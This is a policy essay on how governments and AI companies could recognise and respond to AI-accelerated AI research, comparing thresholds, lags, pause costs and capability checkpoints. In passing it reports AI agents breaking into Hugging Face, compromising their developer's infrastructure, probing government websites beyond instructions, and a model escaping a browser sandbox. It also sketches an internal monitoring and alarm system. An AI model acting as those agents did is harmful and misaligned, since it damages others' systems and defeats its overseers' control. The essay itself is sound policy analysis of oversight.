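Campaigners attract attention and donations when people are alarmed. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group, joined the "MisAnthropic Statement", which accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while it "races to build it first" (Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026)). Anthropic says it wants AI companies to compete on safety, and that a company has to succeed commercially to show this is possible.

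Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the statement's signatories included Nobel and Turing prize winners, Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, and "Beff Jezos", the pseudonymous founder of a movement for faster AI development. People with such different aims are less likely to have agreed because of a shared interest. But they agreed that Anthropic doesn't deserve its reputation for safety, and an official can't tell from that how near self-improving AI is.

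Evaluators have faced suspicion too. QbitAI's article describes how the blogger Kevin Bass traced financial links between Anthropic's early investors, charities, safety groups and outside evaluators, and named the network the "AI Doom Machine". Because of these links, sceptics would find the same conclusion more persuasive from an evaluator outside the network than from METR. But the links don't show that anyone's findings are wrong, since people who share a worry often fund the same organisations.

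### Statements that cost the speaker something

A statement usually deserves more weight when it runs against the speaker's interest. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a company's research has doubled in speed, and its executives then announce that it has. If the claim helps to sell shares, they might make it 90% of the time when it is true and 60% of the time when it is false, so the official should raise the estimate only to 39%. If the claim would seriously harm their interests, they might make it 40% of the time when it is true and 5% of the time when it is false, so the estimate should rise to 77%. In the second case, their silence should lower the estimate only to 21%, because they would often keep quiet about a real doubling.

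A simple rule is to believe people who speak against their own interest, but it is hard to work out what that interest is. Amodei seems to have spoken against his in his September essay, where he asked for his company's main product to improve more slowly when the company was about to sell shares. Trump asked when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. He meant this as a reason for suspicion, but under the rule it would be a reason to believe them.

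However, Amodei wanted the whole industry to slow down together, which would protect Anthropic's position near the front, and Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone. Amodei also asked the government to exempt talks about a slowdown from antitrust law, which normally restricts agreements between competitors. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks accused the companies of wanting to "form a cartel" and told them that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence. So the essay is only modest evidence that AI research is accelerating dangerously. It would have been much stronger evidence if Anthropic had slowed down alone.

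Sacks also said something that seems to run against his interest. The day after that exchange, while still opposing an industry-wide slowdown, he told Bloomberg that American standards for transparency and audits would be a good idea. 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, adds that he wanted the auditors to be truly independent of the companies. An official might take this as a sign that even a leading critic of the alarm was privately worried.

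But members of Congress from both parties were already moving towards such rules, so Sacks gave up little by supporting them. He had also just questioned METR's independence, which would let him accept audits in principle and still reject the most thorough one so far. His support would mean more if he named in advance an auditor whose findings he would accept.

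## Can a definition written in advance settle whether the point has been reached?

People can avoid some of these suspicions by agreeing on what would count as proof before they know whom the answer will help. Katja Grace's idea of building an alarm in advance and Anthropic's acceleration threshold both work this way. If Larkfield's executives had agreed in January to act once the index rose twice as fast as before, they would have had much less to argue about in May. OpenAI gives a similar reason for the thresholds it first published in December 2023, long before its models came near them. It says it wanted a guide for noticing progress and planning its response.

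But a trigger written in advance may be too vague to apply, or it may measure something that stops tracking the danger. The people who apply it may have a stake in the answer, and those who wrote it may change it when it is close to being met. A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft had all four problems.

### The AGI clause

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, but not AGI itself. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is adequate for a mission statement, but in a contract, lawyers could argue for years about what "most" and "highly" mean.

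Willison (2026) recounts in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that the companies later agreed on a number. In December 2024 The Information reported that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. The systems only had to be able to earn this profit, so somebody would still have had to forecast it instead of checking the accounts. Profit also depends on prices and competitors, so a company could earn $100 billion from a good office assistant, or automate its research while losing money.

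OpenAI had a large stake in whether AGI had been reached. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, Microsoft could have lost access to OpenAI's technology under their old deal as soon as OpenAI's board declared AGI. TechRadar described the clause as rather vague and said only OpenAI could invoke it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced the change but did not name the experts or give the definition they would use. If the panel confirmed the declaration, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. But the definition mattered much less than before, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models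 and products until 2032, including those built after AGI, and its access to the research methods would end after 2030 in any case.

The panel could have stopped OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, which was the main risk to Microsoft, but it could not have acted if OpenAI had said nothing. With a safety threshold, the greater risk is usually that a company says nothing, because admitting it has crossed the threshold may force it to slow down. An outside panel for such a threshold would need the power to start an inquiry itself.

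In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that their definition of AGI and the process for declaring it were unchanged. New terms announced on 27 April made both irrelevant (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Decoder both concluded that the AGI clause was gone. OpenAI had never declared AGI under it.

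Both companies had good lawyers and billions of dollars at stake, and they chose fixed dates over a better definition. This suggests that careful drafting is unlikely to settle what AGI is. Governments can't do the same, because they can't set the date when a crunch period starts.

A trigger can also be precise but secret. In February 2026 Amazon promised OpenAI $15 billion and a further $35 billion later. Muppidi, Gardizy and Holmes, in *Amazon's $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI Could Hinge on IPO, AGI*, reported that the money could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. Amazon's filing mentioned a milestone that would force it to pay, but GeekWire found the definition blacked out. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, appeared to deny that the milestone was AGI, saying "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached".

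According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), Amazon had paid in full by August, although OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon didn't state in its filing which milestones had released the money. Perhaps none had, because the terms quoted in Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) also allowed Amazon to buy the shares whenever it liked. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the payment whether OpenAI had achieved anything in particular.

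### When would OpenAI have to stop?

Developers' own thresholds are closer to the start of a crunch period, because some are about AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels for self-improvement, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two, one for faster progress and one for automation.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
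|---|---|---|
| First threshold | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | The use of AI has made AI progress substantially faster than it was historically |
| Second threshold | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team that works on improving AI, at about the same cost |
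| Evidence | Automated tests, deeper expert tests if needed, and overall judgement | Early-warning tests and overall judgement |
| Who decides | An internal advisory group recommends, the company's leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them | The company's own councils |
| What follows | Tighter security at the first. At the second, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Tighter security, and a safety review before release or large-scale internal use |

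OpenAI has the more definite second threshold and the more drastic response. But *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the threshold would take effect too late. If "several months" means six, research at five times the 2024 pace would produce two and a half years' worth of progress before OpenAI had to stop. The post puts the total at about three years.

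By Cotra's formula, OpenAI's fivefold speedup is much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. For a fivefold speedup, algorithms would have to improve 7 times as fast as usual if they supply two-thirds of normal growth, and 9 times as fast if they supply half. If labour and experiments matter equally, researchers would have to get 49 to 81 times as much done, compared with 6 to 9 times for a doubling. An official who relied on OpenAI's speed test could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

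OpenAI included a second test that could apply earlier, the superhuman research scientist, but did not explain how to recognise one. The test of speed has a similar problem, since OpenAI gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of a generation but no rule for measuring the next one. Whether a company meets the test, and how soon, could therefore depend on how big a step it calls a generation. In September 2026 OpenAI described its research system as an "intern", whereas the High threshold refers to a mid-career engineer, and neither definition includes a test for telling the two apart.

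The LessWrong post suggests halting when an independent body finds that a model's 50% time horizon, as METR measures it, has reached two months. This definition is clearer and might work sooner. Two months of full-time work is about 350 hours, and at the recent rate of doubling, a model that can now do a week's work would get there in about eleven months. But timing three people on each of 30 such tasks would take 15 years of work, so METR would have to estimate most of the times, which would make the result uncertain.

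OpenAI's leaders also have an interest in the answer. In September OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* included building an automated AI researcher in the first of the company's three main goals. Such a system needn't be superhuman, so OpenAI could reach this goal without meeting its definition of Critical. But it still has a strong reason to interpret that definition narrowly. According to the LessWrong post, self-improvement was also the only tracked category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had tested.

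It is unclear who at OpenAI does this work. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI said the team remained (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### A threshold that OpenAI did cross

OpenAI has tested the system once, for hacking rather than self-improvement. A model is Critical in that category if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

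Outsiders and OpenAI at first gave different answers about whether OpenAI's models had reached the Critical threshold. In July, after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have crossed it already. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that it couldn't rule this out for Astra, a then-unreleased model that had not been involved in the break-in. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the threshold. The model had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a web browser's protections and take full control of a well-defended operating system. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September.

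The framework calls for a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI instead paused some training for two weeks after the break-in and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, while smaller training runs continued. By the time OpenAI's employees confirmed that Astra was Critical, they had also decided that the safeguards were good enough, so the finding didn't prevent the release.

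The threshold still made a difference. OpenAI acted while it was unsure, which is how a safety threshold should work. From 7 August it monitored all use of Astra with tools, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that such monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers. Without a threshold, OpenAI could have said only that Astra was very good at hacking. Instead it had to give a dated public answer on whether Astra had reached the threshold, which critics can compare with what the model turns out to do. Anthropic's threshold had the same effect in November.

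The best argument for vague triggers is that they require somebody to take a position by a certain time, even if the dispute continues. The AGI clause lacked this advantage, since OpenAI never had to say that it had *not* reached AGI. A developer could fix the equivalent gap in its own policy by promising to say every quarter whether the trigger has been met.

Hacking is also much easier to judge than self-improvement. When a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maintainers can confirm it. Outsiders can't confirm a faster pace of research in this way, so a verdict on self-improvement would probably rest, like Anthropic's, on a forecast and on evidence that few people have seen.

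At the end of November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI developers adopt shared limits on how far AI may surpass people, with safeguards required before each step up, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI (2026)* adds that a model's skill at predicting text would be one of the measures, alongside other tests, but that OpenAI left the exact threshold open. Although a prediction threshold would be precise, Ivanov found that around half of the progress in open models didn't show up in this measure, so developers could keep making models more capable without reaching the next limit.

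### Counting operations

Lawmakers have mostly chosen triggers that don't require judging a model's abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ and place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. OpenAI has a separate policy for such laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

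Engineers can estimate the number before training begins. For a typical language model, it is about

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network and the tokens are those in its training text. Suppose Larkfield trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. The total is 6 × 10²⁵, so the model is over the line in Brussels but under it in Sacramento.

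Computation is a clear measure, but its connection with ability weakens as algorithms improve. If the computation needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 25 months. If AI makes algorithms improve two and a half times as fast, which could be enough to double the pace of progress, that drop will take only 10 months. A fixed computation threshold therefore goes out of date fastest during a crunch period, when officials need it most.

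The leading developers will probably stay above the threshold because they keep using more computation. The models that fall below it will be those of smaller companies that catch up using less computation. That is a tolerable fault in a law that decides who must file reports. But the threshold can't be used to tell when a crunch period starts, since the largest models crossed it years ago and AI research didn't change when they did.

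Officials can change these numbers, and sometimes should. The European Commission can amend its threshold without a new law and can designate a model that falls below it. In California, a state agency has to review the definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. Governments can also drop a threshold for reasons unrelated to the evidence. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

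### Banning the signs of superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, takes almost the opposite approach. It would ban AI systems based on what they can do, and it covers those with certain "precursor" traits as well as superintelligence. Covering precursors makes sense because, if a law applied only to superintelligence, officials might have nothing to enforce until a company had built a system that nobody could control.

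Early signs of a very capable system tend to appear in much weaker ones. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, made this objection in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...*. Supporters of the ban could fairly answer that the bill is meant to pause advanced AI now, so they don't mind if it covers some existing systems. But if today's models already have the traits in the definition, officials can't use those traits as a warning that something has changed.

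In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. That ban would target the danger more directly, but courts would have to decide when AI is building better AI, and a model that writes 90% of a company's code already does some of that.

### How the triggers compare

| Trigger | Are the terms clear? | Does it track the danger? | Who judges? | Has it changed? |
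|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI clause | No, apart from the profit figure | Poorly, since profit depends on the market | OpenAI, then OpenAI and a panel | Twice, then dropped |
| OpenAI's Critical self-improvement | Partly | Yes, but late | OpenAI | OpenAI expected to revise it before reaching Critical |
| Google DeepMind's faster progress | No | Yes | Google DeepMind | Lost its example of a doubling in 2025 |
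| Computing thresholds | Yes | Less each year | Developers count, and regulators can check | Officials can amend the EU's, and Trump revoked Biden's |
| Precursor traits | Disputed | Possibly, but too early to mark a start | The government | Casar now also wants a narrower ban |

The clearest trigger in the table, computation, is among the least informative. Lawmakers can define it exactly because it is simple. The triggers that track AI research best leave the most to the developer's judgement, because the speed of research depends on many things that nobody has learned to measure well.

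A developer can change a threshold without weakening it. In 2025 OpenAI improved its framework by replacing a broad category called "model autonomy" with separate ones and giving self-improvement its own thresholds. It also removed persuasion from the framework and allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to announce this publicly, show that relaxing them did not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and stay more careful than the competitor. These are real conditions, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

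Google DeepMind's change is harder to defend. In February 2025 it gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially faster progress. By September it had removed the example, so it now has more room to dispute whether it has reached the threshold.

It also matters when a developer changes its definition. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. But OpenAI judged Astra by the existing definition and left the larger revision for later. Other developers could make this a rule by promising not to apply a changed threshold to any model they have already begun to train.

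### Three verdicts on one model

Suppose that by November Larkfield's index is rising 2.2 times as fast as it used to, largely because of AI. The company's model writes the code and runs the experiments, but people choose the experiments because the model chooses badly. It beats people at 60% of the work they do on computers, and that kind of work earns two-thirds of all wages. Everyone agrees on these facts.

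| Definition | Has Larkfield reached it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's acceleration threshold | Yes, if the trend seems likely to continue | 2.2 is more than 2 |
| OpenAI's Critical self-improvement | No | 2.2 is less than 5, and the model is not a superhuman scientist |
| AGI in OpenAI's charter | Nobody can say | The model beats people at most computer work, but at only 40% of all paid work |

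More data would not make these verdicts agree, because the definitions are about different things. The disagreement is harmless if each definition leads to a suitable response. Larkfield could sensibly start monitoring its research more closely at 2.2 and wait for a higher figure before halting development. The disagreement becomes a problem when an executive tells a minister that the company "has not reached the threshold" and the minister doesn't ask which threshold the executive means.

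## If the start were recognised, would there be time to act?

Suppose the minister does ask which threshold, and learns that AI has doubled the speed of Larkfield's research. The government can still act usefully only if

recognition lag + response lag < the period in which action still works

The time to act ends when a measure would come too late to help, for example because people can no longer control the AI systems or a rival has already stolen them. Nobody knows in advance how long that time will be, because it depends largely on how fast AI advances.

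At a steady pace of 2, a one-year delay costs two years of progress at the old rate. If the pace starts at 2 and doubles every six months, it is 2 × 2^(2t) after t years, and the cost of the delay is

∫₀¹ 2 × 2^(2t) dt = 3 / ln 2 ≈ 4.3 years

These figures are only illustrative, since nobody has observed such a doubling. In the second case, 1.4 years' worth of progress happens during the first six months of delay and 2.9 years' worth during the next six, so developers and governments fall further behind with each month of delay than with the one before.

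Larkfield's researchers began using the model in February. The executives accepted nine months later that research had sped up, and the board's changes would take about eight months more, or about 17 months in all. Suppose the changes would help only if they took effect before AI had made three years of progress at the old rate. If AI progressed steadily at twice the old rate, Larkfield would have 18 months, which is just enough. If the pace started at twice the old rate and doubled every six months, Larkfield would have less than 10 months, and nine of them would have passed before the executives accepted that research had sped up.

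### How fast could it go?

In November, Cotra argued that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Häggström notes that Cotra calls the extrapolation naive because it oversimplifies. Under Cotra's formula, researchers need more and more help from AI just to keep the pace at 2, so the acceleration compounds only if AI improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

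Lifland and colleagues give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually every task before 2028, barring a deliberate slowdown. They expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers at some point in 2027, so the two milestones could be only months apart. One of their methods, a toy model by Tom Davidson, gives about a year to superintelligence, but only if better software can sustain the acceleration without more chips. When they kept only the runs of their main model in which AI had sped up progress 1.2-fold by May 2026, the forecast dates moved later, because the speedup had grown more slowly in those runs.

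The research group Forethought concluded that the first AI systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, even with a fixed amount of computing power. It found that AI software had probably improved faster than the research effort behind it had grown. Suppose software becomes three times as efficient each time research effort doubles. Once AI does the research, the same chips can then run three times as many AI researchers, which is more than the doubling needed for the next threefold gain.

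That fixed amount is also one of the main obstacles Forethought considered, because AI researchers must share it for their experiments. Training also takes time. If each new model needs three months of training, even perfect researchers can produce only four generations a year, unless they find a way to train models faster or improve them without retraining them from scratch.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when an acceleration would continue even if a company added no people or chips. For growth to speed up, a 1% gain in efficiency has to raise the size of the next year's gain by more than 1%. If algorithms become twice as efficient, for example, growth speeds up if the yearly gain becomes 2.1 times as large, but slows down, ending the acceleration, if the gain becomes only 1.9 times as large.

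For an acceleration in research to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise research productivity by an estimated 15% or more. Since the launch of coding agents, the gain has been around 9% per point. Over ten points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, short of the required factor of 4. However, the gain per point has been rising, and the 9% figure relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, which are often wrong.

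This result, from September, is compatible with METR's later finding that Anthropic's pace had doubled. Anthropic kept adding chips and staff, so its acceleration could be real but not self-sustaining. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, two of the paper's authors, also warned in a note for METR (2026) that their estimates were very rough. They listed several ways an acceleration could stall, such as a shortage of data or AI that is good only at research, but did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

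*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that the pace of AI progress is a poor guide to whether that progress feeds itself. It defines a reproduction number for AI, like the one used for epidemics. If the number is above 1, the effects of each improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and if it is below 1, they fade. If each cycle's gains were 10% larger than the last, the gains would take more than seven cycles to double. AI research could therefore be feeding itself long before anyone saw a dramatic acceleration. A company could also progress quickly with a number below 1 because it had excellent researchers and plenty of chips.

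The shortest estimates therefore assume that AI's help will grow faster than new ideas become harder to find, that a shortage of chips won't hold up experiments for long, and that AI will learn the parts of research it does badly. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* identifies the last of these as a key assumption of *AI 2027*, in which coding agents mature into research agents that understand experiments better. If any of these assumptions is wrong, there could be several years to act. A government whose lags add up to 17 months is relying on at least one of them being wrong.

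### Stopping is faster than fixing

A company can stop its own work almost at once. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with many more restrictions. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release.

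The repairs took longer. Staff had to decide separately for each piece of work whether it could safely resume. On 18 August OpenAI said that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to more secure systems.

OpenAI paused training again in late September, only hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Condon (2026) reports that the incidents dated from the summer. The pause therefore came weeks or months after the agents misbehaved.

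Governments can also move fast when they already have the legal power. The US export-control order of 12 June took Anthropic's two most advanced models off the market, and they returned 19 days later. But such an order would not necessarily slow research inside the company.

New laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, 52 months after the proposal. At a pace of 2, AI would make more than eight years of progress in that time. The original proposal had no rules for such models. ChatGPT came out 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers had to add rules while still negotiating the rest of the Act. In June 2026 Amodei worried that even the more recent policies were at least a year out of step with AI.

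The times in this table are rough estimates based on these cases and on earlier laws and treaties.

| Action | Time needed | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Pause a training run | Hours or days | The company's executives |
| Take a model off the market | Days or weeks | A law that already allows it |
| Move research to more secure systems | Weeks or months | Engineers and spare computing power |
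| Pass a law and put it into effect | One to four years | Legislators, and time for companies to comply |
| Agree on an international limit and verify it | Years | Rivals' consent, and ways to check on them |

Most of the quick measures stop something, while the slow ones require people to build something or reach an agreement. A pause can make time for the slow measures, but a company that pauses alone gains very little time. If Cotra is right that the leading developers will be within about a month of each other, a two-week pause would use up about half the leader's advantage. If a rival then took the lead, it might be less careful.

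A government may also recognise a danger and decide not to slow down. In September President Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, but then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. Better measurements can shorten the recognition lag, but they can't make a government respond if it thinks slowing down is more dangerous.

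### What would a false alarm cost?

Officials who wait for certainty will usually be late, but officials who act on every warning will often be wrong. A simple rule from decision theory balances the two errors. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, C the cost of acting needlessly, and L the loss from failing to act when the danger is real. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C, and waiting has an expected cost of p × L. Acting is therefore better when

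p > C / (C + L)

If a needless three-month pause across the industry would cost $50 billion, and failing to pause in a real emergency would cost $950 billion, governments should order the pause once they think an emergency is more than 5% likely.

The answer changes if they wait. Suppose that by November the same pause would prevent only a tenth of the loss, because AI is already much more capable. For this decision, L falls to $95 billion and the threshold rises to 34%. An official who gave the danger a 10% chance in May should have supported the pause then, but by November even a 30% chance would not justify it. A stronger measure might still be worthwhile, but it would probably cost more and take longer.

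The threshold also depends on who pays. If Larkfield bore the whole $50 billion but only a hundredth of the $950 billion loss, it would have little reason to pause until it was 84% sure. Its executives could follow the rule and still wait far longer than the public would want.

The main objection is that nobody knows how much harm a needless pause (C) or a catastrophe (L) would do. A needless pause would delay useful products, might let a rival catch up, and could make people less willing to believe the next warning. There is no agreed way to value the loss from a catastrophe on the scale of humanity, and if officials set L high enough, the rule requires a pause however unlikely the danger is. Someone who cares most about losing to China can set C high enough to reach the opposite conclusion.

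The objection is strong for expensive measures. For cheap ones, officials can use the rule to calculate how large L would have to be to justify the spending. At a probability of 1%, spending $20 million on independent evaluators makes sense if they would prevent a loss of about $2 billion. Almost any catastrophe would cost more than that, so officials don't need an exact estimate of L. At the same probability, the $50 billion pause would have to prevent a loss of about $5 trillion, and reasonable people could disagree about whether it would.

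A pause can come too early even if the danger is real. One concern raised in the debate Patel hosted was that people "still won't understand what's at stake" if developers pause now. Public support might then run out before a pause would do the most good. But support might also grow during a pause if people used the time to explain the danger.

### Deciding before the alarm

The easiest way to shorten the response lag is to prepare. Cotra told Wiblin that society needs a plan to redirect AI labour towards the problems AI creates. A company could choose safety projects in advance, reserve chips for them, and practise moving its AI labour to them for a day to find out what goes wrong. A government could draft its orders and check that it has the legal power to issue them. Larkfield had done none of this, which is partly why its board's changes would take until summer.

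Setting a default response to a warning sign in advance can shorten the recognition lag. OpenAI now does this for its agents. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they page staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, rather than on the analysts, as at Larkfield.

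Larkfield could adopt a similar rule for its pace of progress. The safety plan would start if the index rose twice as fast as before for three months, unless the analysts found another cause within 30 days. The decision would have come in June, four months after the acceleration began. With a prepared plan that took one month to carry out, the two lags would total 5 months instead of 17, which is short enough for even the faster of the two scenarios.

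Such a rule would sometimes give false alarms, since a company's index can also jump when the company releases several years of delayed work at once. The first automatic response should therefore be cheap and easy to reverse, such as closer monitoring or extra chips for safety research. Some researchers also doubt that anyone can find the right trigger. Bodkin and colleagues cite a survey of 25 AI researchers, 14 of whom ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. One participant warned that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the risk of an intelligence explosion.

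### Pacing by capability

In 2026 Dario Amodei also proposed pacing development with capability checkpoints, which tie precautions to how capable AI has become instead of to a date. Nobody has to recognise an acceleration before the precautions apply. Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on a capability index, and regulators review them every three months. The models gain about 4 points between reviews, but would gain 15 if the pace doubled twice. A checkpoint every 5 points would limit the gain between reviews to 5 points at any pace.

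Checkpoints work only if the company waits for the result. A company gaining 60 points a year on the index would reach a new checkpoint every month. METR spent eleven weeks on its assessment of Anthropic, so a company that kept working during a review that long would pass two more checkpoints before getting the first result. If it waited, the speed of its research would matter less, because the reviewers would control when it could continue. Checkpoints would also have every weakness of the index they are based on, and developers would have a strong incentive to keep their scores just below the next one.

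According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lifland and colleagues have proposed two other limits. One is a mandatory delay before a company may use a new model for AI research. Suppose that in the earlier illustration, where the pace of progress doubles every six months, each doubling comes from one new model. A three-month delay would stretch the doubling time to nine months, and a year of inaction would then allow 3.3 years of progress instead of 4.3. Evaluators would also get three months to test each model before it helped build the next. The delay would be hard to enforce from outside the company, though, because internal use leaves few traces.

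The other limit is a cap on the computing power that a company may use to make AI more capable. It would address a problem OpenAI had in August, when researchers who lost access to Astra used most of the chips for other models. OpenAI concluded that discussions about the pace of progress should cover what happens to computing power freed by new controls. A cap could direct that computing power to safety research, as Cotra's plan requires. However, inspectors would have to decide which experiments count as safety research, and some would also make AI more capable.

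Each of these limits would work better if all the leading developers adopted it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that they had all signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, but that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. A shared checkpoint would at least make the companies face the same test at the same level of capability, instead of each judging its own safeguards.

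The companies would also need to know what would make it safe to continue. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Paul Christiano has called for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better place. Researchers would still have to turn "much better" into tests that a model could fail. OpenAI admitted in September that it did not yet know how to get safely to full recursive self-improvement, so it could not yet write the test for the last checkpoint.
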